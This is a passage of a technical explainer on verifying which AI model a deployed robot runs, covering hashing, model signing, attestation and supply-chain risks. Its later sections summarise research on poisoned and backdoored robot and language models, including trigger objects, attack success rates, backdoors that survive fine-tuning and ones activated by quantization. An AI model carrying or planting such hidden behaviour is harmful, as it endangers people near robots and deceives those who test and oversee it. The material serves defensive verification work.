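# Verifying which AI model is running inside a deployed robot or device

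## What has to be shown, and the parts the check is built from

Verifying a deployed AI model means establishing which model is running inside a robot or device, using evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever built or operates it. This is necessary because the people who test a model, install it and stand near the machine are usually different. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot, and the maker names the model inside and provides a test report for that model. The hospital's engineers can watch the robot drive, but they cannot see which model its computer loaded. A substitute could drive just as well for months before encountering a situation it handles worse.

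In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk he gave as director of an industry consortium for protected computing, Bursell imagines asking a colleague he does not trust to run a program in a protected environment. If the colleague says he has done so, Bursell cannot trust the answer, and asking again does not help. Bursell proposes having the hardware produce the answer instead, because hardware is much harder to tamper with, though not impossible.

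### The model and the robot around it

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and together with the model's structure they determine what it computes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that anyone can reuse or modify published weights, so a tested model may have many near-copies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but not the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or any database the model consults while answering. This definition is sensible, but it makes checking a robot harder, because two machines with identical weights can behave differently if their instructions differ.

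The model being verified is often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) lists the sizes of the three parts of one such model, π0: a vision component with 400 million weights, a language model with 2 billion, and an "action expert" with 300 million that generates the movements. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is about 5.4 gigabytes.

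*From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes running a model of this kind on a four-legged robot with an arm. The team started from MolmoAct2, a family of models with published weights, and retrained part of it for their robot. When they first had the model predict one second of movement at a time, the robot moved jerkily because each new plan replaced the last before the robot had settled. Predicting ten actions at five per second worked better. Other software carried out the actions. The arm received the whole sequence as one trajectory, while a separate program sent the walking base commands fifty times a second. Saying that this robot runs MolmoAct2 would be true but would not identify the model, because the retrained weights match no file that MolmoAct2's developers released.

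Robots also spread their computing over several machines. One example is the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took one apart and found a main control board with interfaces to the motor drivers, along with persistent connections to outside servers. The maker also advertises continuous software updates over the network. In *SONIC* (2025), the model that controlled a G1's movements ran 50 times a second on an onboard Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, while another loop streamed commands 500 times a second. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), the Jetson on a G1 still handled perception and control, but the language models that directed the robot ran mostly on the servers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and hashing every file on the robot would not have identified a model running there.

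Some robots split their computing between on-board hardware and the cloud because of timing and model size. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes robots that compute everything on board, robots that send everything to the cloud, and mixtures of the two. A robot's fast loop has to respond within tens of milliseconds, but a round trip to the cloud alone averages about 100 milliseconds. Large models are hard to fit on board. OpenVLA, a published vision-language-action model, has about 7 billion weights, while one action predictor small enough to run on a robot in real time has 7.4 million. Newer designs therefore separate slow reasoning from fast control, as *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) also reports. In a mixed design, the software may decide at each step whether to compute on board or in the cloud, so "the model in the robot"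 can be two models in two places, used in turn.

### Hashes, signatures and what the hardware adds

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. In practice, changing any bit of the data changes the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a five-gigabyte weights file to 256 bits. Anyone who hashes an identical file gets the same 256 bits, and matching hashes indicate that two files are identical as long as nobody can construct a different file with the same hash.

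A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses that key to compute the signature, usually over a hash of the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature to confirm who vouched for the data, but can't use that key to make a new signature. People can also compare hashes to confirm that two files are the same. In model signing, a maker signs a list of a model's files with the hash of each. On its own, this doesn't show which model a robot is running, because the robot can still load something else.

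To connect the file to the machine, a trusted component on the machine has to compute the file's hash. An intruder who controls the robot's ordinary software can make it return the expected value. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of AI on small devices, concludes that a hash from an untrusted application proves little. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't help much, because a security mechanism in software depends on every component beneath it, as the *Roots of Trust* overview from NIST, the US standards institute, explains. The checks therefore have to start from a root of trust, which is the hardware or fixed code that must be assumed correct for every later check to work.

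When a robot's computer starts, a small fixed program starts a larger one, the bootloader, which starts the core of the operating system, which starts everything else. Secure boot and measured boot both work along this chain. Secure boot blocks software that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of software before running it, but doesn't block any. Suppose the owner reinstalls last year's software, which the maker signed at the time and has since withdrawn. Secure boot alone would allow it because the signature is still valid, which is why Oesch and colleagues also list rollback prevention as a defence. Measured boot would allow it too, but would leave a record that an outsider can notice. Measured boot likewise doesn't keep malware off the robot, but records that it ran.

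That record has to be stored where later software cannot rewrite it. A TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a separate chip or protected firmware that stores boot measurements and signs reports of them. Its current version, TPM 2.0, is an international standard. *RFC 9334*, a reference description of remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, points out that some other component has to send the TPM its values. The TPM does not inspect the computer around it, so if that component supplies a false hash, the TPM will store and sign it.

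A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Unlike a TPM, which holds a record of what started, a TEE runs a program where even an intruder with full control of the operating system should be unable to read or alter it. But an outsider can't tell from isolation alone which program is inside. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy, in which the platform hashes the exact program it loads into the TEE and a hardware root of trust signs a document containing that hash.

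A small trusted execution environment (TEE) is worth the effort because every program that engineers move into it enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. People often forget that this base also includes the remote checking software. Oesch and colleagues note that TEEs on small devices usually have little memory, so most designs place only part of a model inside and leave the rest without that protection.

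Remote attestation combines these parts. A device sends a signed report of its hardware and software state, and another party checks it. The word "attestation" is also used more loosely, and buyers should watch for this, because a supplier who offers it may only mean a signed form. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation, applies the word to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, and to documents that support annual reviews and regulatory filings.

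### Who reports, who judges and who acts

RFC 9334 comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. This document has "Informational" status and is not on the standards track, but its vocabulary is the common one. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, meaning the signed measurements. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements a correct device should report, and gives a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict. For the hospital's robot, an exchange could go like this:

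1. The hospital's checking service sends the robot a fresh random number, called a nonce. The robot (the attester) signs the nonce together with the hashes it recorded when its software and weights loaded, and returns the result as evidence.
2. The service (the verifier) checks that the signature traces back to a genuine chip, that the hashes match the reference values for the approved software and model, and that the nonce is the one it just sent.
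3. The system that assigns deliveries (the relying party) receives the verdict, and either gives the robot work or leaves it in its dock.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same signature, measurement and freshness checks to a server that scores research proposals. Without the signature check, anyone could type the right hashes into a message. Without the comparison, the hospital would learn only that a real chip loaded something. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report on Monday and send it again on Friday, after changing the model. The verifier's result also has to lead to action. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, warns that a verifier has no effect on security if its results go into a log nobody reads.

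Besides these three, RFC 9334 defines roles for the administrators who set the rules that the verifier and the relying party apply, and two roles that a manufacturer typically fills. An endorser vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign properly, and a reference value provider supplies the values for comparison. In one of the RFC's examples, a manufacturer releases an AI model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass attestation, so that customers cannot copy it. The manufacturer is the relying party in that example, and the customer is the party it doesn't trust. In the hospital's case, the hospital is the relying party and wants to check the robot's maker. If it accepts both the endorsement and the reference values from the maker, it is still taking the maker's word.

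A robot is also a composite device in RFC 9334's sense, one whose trustworthiness depends on several parts that each produce evidence. The RFC's example is a large network router whose main slot collects evidence from the other slots and forwards it. Unitree's four-legged Go2 is built in a similar way. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that it contains a low-level motor controller, a main processor and an internal switch that connects modules such as the Nvidia AI computer. A report from the main processor alone would not cover the AI computer, where the weights are likely to be.

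### Who might cause the wrong model to run

People sometimes install the wrong model on a robot by accident. Bicakci lists a misconfigured model version alongside a deliberately substituted one, and the Trusted Computing Group notes that a single bad software update can make a whole fleet unsafe. Evidence that can reveal a deliberate swap will usually reveal an accidental one too.

Deliberate substitution is harder, and how hard depends on the access a person has. Oesch and colleagues distinguish someone who can only choose a device's inputs and watch its outputs, someone who controls software outside the protected part, someone who holds the device and can read its storage or measure its power use, and someone with a laboratory who can open the chip. They treat compromised suppliers and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios. A buyer will more naturally think in terms of people:

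| Who | What they can do | What is there to stop or expose them | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Take over the operating system through the network and replace software or weights | Secure boot blocks unsigned software at the next start; measured boot and a TPM expose changes; a TEE shields what runs inside it | Changes after start-up that nothing measures |
| Owner or operator | Use administrator rights to install an old version or a retrained model | Rollback prevention; remote attestation to someone other than the owner | The owner can keep the robot offline and send no report |
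| Someone with the robot on a workbench | Read storage, use debug connections, disturb the power supply | Keys that never leave the chip; physically hardened hardware | Many TEEs offer little against physical attack |
| Supplier | Alter a model, program or component before delivery | Model signing and provenance records; attestation of genuine hardware | A supplier with a valid signing key |
| Maker | Choose the weights, sign them and supply the reference values | Independent tests of those exact weights; public hashes; a root of trust from another company | A hidden fault that the testers also missed |

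Most designs do not try to defend against an attacker who has the device on a workbench. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking AI results on small devices, assumes that attackers will not use side channels (inferring secrets from signals such as power use), deliberately induce faults or make invasive changes to the hardware. It describes this as the usual assumption for the kind of TEE it uses. Researchers have broken TEEs with such attacks. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on the verifier's own premises but distrust an identical one in someone else's hands.

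The maker is a different problem, because much of the research assumes it can be trusted. Kiri and colleagues trust the model's provider because the provider chooses the model anyway and so gains nothing by faking a result. Oesch and colleagues, in their main scenario, also trust the model's owner and its release process. These assumptions suit work on protecting a provider's model on somebody else's device, but they don't suit the hospital, which wants to know whether the maker installed what it promised. A maker could install something else without any bad motive. Running a large model entirely on board means compressing it to fit, according to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, and the compressed weights are no longer the ones tested at full size.

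Other people are the main constraint on a maker. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. It suggests that many customers share one vetted audit and that vendors enter their released software in public logs. A log makes it much harder to give one customer a special build and hide it afterwards, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked at what was logged. It also helps if different companies certify the chip and sell the robot, because a false report would then probably require both to cooperate.

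### Stored, in use, safe

Saying that a robot "runs the approved model" may mean that the right weights are stored on it, that it is using them, or that they are safe. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

Hashing and attestation mainly check what is stored on the device. Kiri and colleagues write that remote attestation certifies "what software is installed" but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Oesch and colleagues make the same point about models, noting that even a trustworthy measurement covers only the moment it was taken, and that a correct file in storage does not prove that a later computation used it. For example, a robot's onboard computer can hold the approved weights, with a matching hash, while its software sends the camera images to a server where another model answers.

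Showing that the right weights are in use requires proof of execution, which is evidence that named code ran to completion and produced a given output. According to Kiri and colleagues, this evidence has to rule out a result that was forged without any computation, came from another device, came from the right device using a different model, or came from code that stopped halfway or was not the named code. A robot adds two difficulties. First, Oesch and colleagues warn that someone can alter the images on their way into the model or the commands on their way out even when the computation is correct, so the evidence ought to cover the whole path from camera to motor. Second, the evidence has to cover many outputs, since a model that runs 50 times a second produces 1.44 million of them in an eight-hour shift.

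Hashing cannot establish that a model is safe, because safety depends on how the model behaves. Bicakci states that attestation does not certify that a model made a good decision, and Xie and colleagues state that it proves the identity of code, not that the code is harmless. If a maker's official release contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, every signature will be valid and every hash will match. Oesch and colleagues see behavioural testing as the main way to detect such a backdoor, but concede that a finite set of tests can miss the trigger.

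Test results apply to this robot only if the testers used the same weights it runs, and ideally they also used the same surrounding software. Oesch and colleagues propose that each device's approved manifest (the list of what it should contain) cover the image preprocessing, the runtime and the AI chip's configuration as well as the model. A hospital with a good test report and a valid attestation still has to compare the model hashes in the two documents. If the hashes differ, the tests were done on a different model from the one in the robot.

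## Fixing which model is meant with hashes and signatures

Comparing the hash in a test report with the hash from a robot works only if both parties hashed the same things. Agreeing on what to hash is difficult because much of what determines a robot's behaviour lies outside the main weights file, and installing a model usually changes that file.

For example, a warehouse robot might use a vision-language-action model with 3 billion weights to pick goods from shelves. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the weights take up about 6 gigabytes. An outside laboratory has tested the model, the maker has published the model's hash, and the warehouse's owner wants to know whether the robots in the warehouse run that model.

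### What counts as the model

GR00T N1.7, a model that Nvidia has published for humanoid robots, is about the same size. The installation guide, Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, lists ten files to download, totaling about 6.5 gigabytes. Two hold weights, and the rest are small files of settings, statistics and indexes. The component that handles vision and language is a separate download, and one number in the settings makes the loading program discard 12 of that component's 28 text layers. Changing that number would change the network, but the hashes of the weights files would still match.

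Besides the main weights, all of these can change what the warehouse robot does:

- Adapters are small files of extra weights that adjust a large model for one task. Loading a different adapter changes the robot's movements but leaves the main file alone.
- Configuration files set the structure of the network, the scale of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes the robot body it drives. In Nvidia's *Exporting to ONNX / TensorRT*, one setting selects which of five robots the exported model will control.
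- The tokenizer cuts an instruction into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input, and the action decoder turns the model's output into movements. A faulty decoder could double every speed.
- Inference software carries out the calculation, and two versions of it can round numbers differently.
- Standing instructions reach the model through a template that combines them with each new request. As Liu and Tsai note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), earlier researchers hid backdoors in such templates without altering any weights.
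- A cloud fallback sends some requests to a model on a server.

Signing only the weights therefore leaves the other files in a release open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that works when publishers sign only part of a release. The attack fails if the defender signs the whole bundle and checks it when the model runs. Publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and settings as code that users will edit.

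Some parts don't fit into one bundle, though. The warehouse may rewrite its standing instructions every week, and the inference software has its own update schedule. Nvidia signs its software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, separately from its models. If the model runs in the cloud, whoever runs the server has to supply the evidence.

### Why the installed file doesn't match the published one

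Engineers often convert the published file to make it faster or smaller before a robot runs it. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the warehouse robot's weights from 6 gigabytes to about 1.5. Compilation then turns the network into a program for one type of chip.

Converting a model speeds it up enough that makers will want to do it. On GR00T, Jetson AI Lab cut the time for one prediction from about 126 milliseconds to 40, which took the robot from 8 predictions a second to 25. The conversion script splits the network into components, uses 10 samples of robot data to decide how to round the numbers, and compiles the result into eight files called engines, which mix 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit precision. In one comparison, the converted model's output was almost the same as the original's, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997,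 where 1 means that two outputs point in exactly the same direction. Yet none of the eight files has a hash that matches a published one. Testing is needed to determine whether the small difference in output affects safety.

Repeating the conversion may not give the same files either. TensorRT, the Nvidia software that compiles the engines, times several ways of doing each calculation on the chip and keeps the fastest. Nvidia's *How TensorRT Works* explains that other work on the chip and changes in clock speed disturb the timing, so TensorRT can choose differently from one build to the next. Those choices change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Nvidia's *Precision Control* adds that engines from repeated builds typically don't return bit-identical results. If every robot in the warehouse compiles its own engines, two robots can start from the same signed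 file and end up with different engines that match nothing the maker has published.

Liu and Tsai measured how common the problem is for language models that people run on their own computers. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantized models in GGUF, a popular file format, they could assess 198. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data seemed to be available, and only the software version and build settings were missing.

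They also reproduced the cause, which other engineers had already traced to one arithmetic step. To compute a × b + c, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only at the end. When two candidate scales for a block of weights are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the program picks, which also changes the block's 4-bit codes. When they quantized the same file on two kinds of processor, the output bytes differed in three of the four formats they tried.

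### Signing every version or repeating the conversion

The simpler remedy is to treat each converted model as a new model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that whoever retrains, quantizes or otherwise alters a model sign the result. This takes little work when there are few versions. By default, Nvidia guarantees an engine only for the operating system, processor type, GPU model and TensorRT version that produced it. A maker with a thousand identical robots could therefore compile once, sign the engines and send the same files to all of them. Nvidia recommends a similar arrangement for servers with several customers, and warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running an untrusted program. Jetson AI Lab's *TensorRT Edge-LLM on Jetson* instead has each device build its own engines, so the maker has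 no common hash to publish.

A signature on a converted file shows who vouches for it, but not that the file came from the tested model. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. In the warehouse, the converter is probably the robot's maker, so the owner would still be relying on the maker's word.

If the conversion were reproducible, anyone with the original weights could repeat it and compare hashes, which would remove that reliance. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four collections whose publisher had released the inputs. With only the publisher's description, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision of each part of the network, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one kind of processor and five on another. The remaining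 4-bit file came from an older software release whose output also depended on the instruction set of the machine that built the file.

In the one model where Liu and Tsai measured its effect, the rounding setting raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) by 0.06%, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Publishers would also have to release their calibration results, because Liu and Tsai could not recompute them. When they tried with the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using their own version changed 141 of the 335 parts of the resulting model. They propose that the converter sign a manifest of every input and setting, and that independent parties repeat the conversion and publish whether it matched.

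Their results come from a program that quantizes language models on ordinary processors, and don't carry over directly to a robot's TensorRT engines. Nvidia offers an editable timing cache that lets engineers force the same choices in every build. This removes the main source of variation that Nvidia describes, but identical choices don't guarantee identical files.

It isn't safe to accept a rebuild that is only nearly identical, though it would be easier. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that about 2 million small edits could pass as ordinary differences between untampered builds. By slightly changing only the weights for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. They therefore insist on exact matches. Where nobody can repeat a conversion exactly, they suggest a trusted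 execution environment that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, so that a buyer would trust the chip instead of the converter.

### Building and signing the manifest

Once the parties have agreed on the files, they need a standard way to name and sign them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published one in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A free tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), implements it. For the warehouse robot, the process would go like this:

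1. The maker puts the weights, settings, tokenizer and other files in one folder. The tool hashes each file, or each piece of a very large file, and lists every path with its hash. This list is the manifest.
2. The tool arranges the manifest in a fixed form, so that the same files always give the same list. It can also compute one root hash for the whole list, which lets a test report or contract refer to the model by a single value.
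3. The maker signs the manifest. The tool saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, along with the certificate or other material needed for checking, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The warehouse's engineer runs the tool on the delivered folder. It checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If one file differs, the check fails.

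One signature over the whole list is safer than a signature for each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine last year's weights with this year's settings, and every signature would still be valid. The list also allows partial checks. A release may include the same model in several formats, and CoSAI notes that a user can verify just the files they need.

An auditor should also check which files the manifest leaves out. The tool ignores files from the version-control system Git, and users can tell it to ignore others. Leaving out a log of code changes is harmless, but leaving out a settings file that the robot reads is not.

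Signed statements can cover more than file hashes. CoSAI describes claims about how a model was made or what it scored on a test. The person or company that signs such a claim may still be wrong or lying, but the signature lets the buyer know who is responsible if the claim turns out to be false.

Hashing takes time, and robot makers may be tempted to skip it at start-up. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At four bytes per weight, that model would be about as large as the warehouse robot's. Conventional hashing is slow because each step depends on the result of the one before. A hash tree avoids this by cutting the data into blocks, hashing each block separately, and combining the hashes in layers until one root hash remains. A GPU can process many blocks at once, and anyone who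 has the root can check a single block with only a few other hashes. Using hash trees and a related method on a GPU, Gan and Ghodsi checked models as the weights loaded, up to 269 times faster than on the processor. Even without that speedup, a warehouse robot that starts once per shift could probably tolerate a 26-second delay.

### Keys, identities and the public log

OpenSSF's format works with several kinds of key. They differ in what the buyer needs and in what happens after a theft:

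| Way of signing | What the buyer needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The maker's public key, from a source the buyer trusts | A thief can go on signing with the secret key, and nothing ties the key to a name |
| Self-signed certificate | A copy of the certificate | The certificate carries a name, but only the maker vouches for it |
| Certificate from a company's own or an outside authority | The authority's root certificate | The signing key usually lasts for years, and the authority may certify the wrong party |
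| Sigstore's public service | The signer's expected identity and login provider | Someone who takes over the signer's account can sign, though the log will show it |
| Private Sigstore service | The settings and public keys for that service | Outsiders may have no access to its log |

The signing tool lets a maker keep the secret key in a hardware device, where it is harder to steal. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated build system presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signature and certificate go into a public log, and the maker publishes proof of the log entry with the model. Buyers can use that proof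 to check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

This public record is called a transparency log. It is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but should not be able to remove or alter old ones unnoticed. The log uses a hash tree, so a short list of hashes can prove that it contains a given signature. The buyer must also specify whose signature to expect, because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid signature for a model.

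Sigstore's log doesn't stop a thief or a dishonest employee from signing a model in the maker's name, but it does record the signature. Someone has to check for such entries, so the Sigstore project asks signers to watch the log for those under their own identity. Signing with an ordinary key leaves no such record.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which website distributed it, because a file uploaded to two sites carries the same signature on both. This is a minor gap for the warehouse, because if the signer and the hashes are right, the bytes are the ones the maker signed, whichever site they came from.

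### Who signs models, and who checks

Nvidia is the largest adopter among the publishers that have described their practice. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, and Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the steps for checking them against its public certificate. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under an IBM identity, but IBM's *Signature verification* still describes this as experimental. OpenSSF also describes its work with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, as an experiment. The signing tool's October 2025 release was labelled "alpha", meaning early software.

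Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that signatures must still be enforced manually when a server downloads a model. The closest it found to an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. The add-on, also shipped by Red Hat, verifies a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts. Nvidia's model-serving software automatically compares downloads with checksums, but Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* treats the signature check as a separate step for the user. Even the GR00T guide, which fixes the exact version of the code to install, has users download the weights from the model hub Hugging Face without a signature check.

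There is also no standard way to give a verifier the expected hash. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a presentation for the certificate company DigiCert, says that firmware has formats for reference values but that model weights and adapters still need them. Until those formats exist, a warehouse that buys robots from three makers may have to write a separate verification procedure for each maker.

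### When outsiders can't see the weights

Many makers will not publish their weights, which limits what a customer can learn from a hash. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, uses a root hash for both public and private models. With a public model, anyone can download the weights, package them with Tinfoil's tool and check whether the root hash matches the one the server reports. This check would expose a provider that had quietly switched to a quantized version to save money.

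When a model's weights are private, customers can only compare its hash with earlier ones. If the hash stays the same, a warehouse owner knows the robots still have last month's model, but not what the model contains or whether it came from the training run the maker describes. If the hash changes, the owner can't tell a bug fix from a cheaper substitute. Reproducible conversion doesn't help either, because repeating the conversion requires the original weights.

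A third party with access to the weights can close part of this gap. A laboratory could examine them under a confidentiality agreement, compute the hash itself and print it in the test report. In Trzupek's example, a regulator wants to know that a hospital's MRI scanner runs only the approved diagnostic model. The regulator would compare the hash in the scanner's attestation with the hash of the version it cleared, and the hospital would not need to see the weights.

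### After the download

A signature check detects only changes made between signing and checking. If the warehouse's engineer verifies the model on Monday and somebody replaces the weights file on Wednesday, the signature is still valid for the original files, but nobody will notice the replacement until something hashes the files again.

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses the model, and CoSAI says the check should ideally happen just before the model loads from disk into memory. Tinfoil warns that whoever controls the underlying machine can still alter the disk after the check has passed, so it verifies the weights at every read.

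## Where a model can be altered before it reaches the robot

Before the warehouse robot receives its model, people record training data, a developer trains and publishes a general model, and the robot's maker retrains that model to pick goods. A build server then converts and packages the result, the maker signs it, and an update service sends it to the warehouse. If someone tampers with the model before the maker signs it, the altered version gets a valid signature.

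### Training data and hired trainers

Vision-language-action models learn from episodes, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often with a person steering it. Recording them is slow, so developers share them. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) reports that LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics project, has a community collection of 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. Using a dataset of 400 episodes, the study tested data poisoning, in which an attacker slips doctored episodes into the training data. The attack required few resources, but the study does not show whether it would work on a much larger collection. Earlier research on language models found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is. If that also holds for robots, making a collection bigger would not protect it and would give an auditor more episodes to search.

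A company can also lose control of its model by paying someone else to train it. *BadVLA* (2025) studied a dishonest trainer who can change the data and the training process but has no access to the finished robot. It tested backdoors in four variants of OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The trigger was a red mug, a red stick, or a block of pixels added to the camera image. Without the trigger, the altered models completed 93.3% to 100% of their tasks, depending on the test, while the originals completed 95% to 98.3%. With the trigger in view, the altered models never completed more than 5%.

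The study scores an attack by multiplying the share of successes that the trigger destroys by the share of ordinary performance that the altered model keeps. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the original model completed 96.7%. The altered model completed 5% with the red stick and 93.3% without it, so the trigger destroyed 94.8% of the successes and the altered model kept 96.5% of the original's performance. The resulting score of 91.5% was the lowest in the main experiment. Average scores for the three triggers ranged from 96.1% to 98.3%.

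An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task, so these scores don't show that an attacker could choose what the arm does instead. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack with that harder goal. It involves poisoning only 1% of the training data, which would be four episodes in a dataset of 400, and is meant to direct the robot's whole movement when a specially designed object comes into view.

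A signature doesn't detect any of this, because the maker signs weights that already contain the backdoor. Ordinary testing would probably miss it too, since a robot that completes 95% of its tasks appears to work normally until someone puts the trigger, a particular red mug, on the shelf. Simpler kinds of poisoning are easier to notice. *BadVLA* tested two for comparison, and both produced models that failed every task even without a trigger.

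### Public repositories

Most malicious files that researchers have found on model repositories attack the computer that opens them and do not change the model's behaviour. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, May 2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run an accompanying script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and keys. The part that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

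The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. These numbers would have misled a developer who judged the model by its popularity. A signature check would have helped if OpenAI had signed the real model and the developer had checked that the signature was OpenAI's.

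Weights files can carry malware too. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two files in a Hugging Face repository that were labelled as adapter weights but, when loaded, ran commands that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The repository already carried an "unsafe" flag, but anyone could still download it. The files used pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs on loading. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found other models on the site that let outsiders send commands to the user's machine. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this kind of attack by storing only numbers and a description of their layout.

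The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries across Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for AI agents.

A harder case for a robot maker is a model with no malware but a hidden fault in its structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) studies a supplier who builds the fault into the network's design before release, without poisoning data or altering weights. The supplier needs no access to the customer's data, instructions or servers. The study assumes that the customer runs standard benchmarks and the usual repository inspection before using the model. The supplier's signature on the faulty model would be valid. If someone else changed the structure later, only a signature on the whole bundle would expose the change.

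### Fine-tuning

A robot maker might hope that retraining a downloaded model on its own clean data, known as fine-tuning, would remove any backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoors survive fine-tuning, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that they lose much of their effect. The later study then planted its own backdoor, called INFUSE, in the parts of a model that fine-tuning changes least. These are the average attack success rates it measured after fine-tuning on clean data:

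| Where the robot was tested | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulation) | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| SimplerEnv (simulation) | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Real-world tasks | 36.6% | 79.8% |

On ordinary tasks, models backdoored with INFUSE succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.4% for standard models. A maker that starts from such a model could do everything right afterwards and still ship the backdoor. Even the weaker result, an attack that works a third of the time, is dangerous in a warehouse where people work near robots.

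*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found similar persistence in language models that browse websites and use software tools. In one test, the backdoor in a poisoned model survived retraining on a verified clean version of its original training data, which should have had a good chance of overriding the hidden behaviour.

The maker's signature can't reveal an inherited backdoor. Checking the original publisher's signature before fine-tuning rules out a copy altered by a third party, but it can't detect a backdoor the publisher released, knowingly or not.

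### Conversion

The converter signs the new files, so a dishonest converter can alter the model and still supply a valid signature. An honest converter can also unknowingly activate a fault that someone else planted. Egashira and colleagues showed this in *Mind the Gap* (2025) with language models they had altered to behave normally at full precision but write insecure code once a user quantized them.

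Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes would not expose this fault, because a faithful rebuild would contain it too, so someone has to test the converted model. The hardware used for the test may also matter. *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a hidden backdoor that exploits differences in how Apple and Nvidia hardware calculate with the same numbers. A laboratory that tests on one chip could miss a fault that appears only on another, even though both machines hold identical, validly signed weights.

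### The build server and the signing key

Build servers are attractive targets because they produce the files that a company signs. The clearest example I know of comes from outside robotics, but it is similar.

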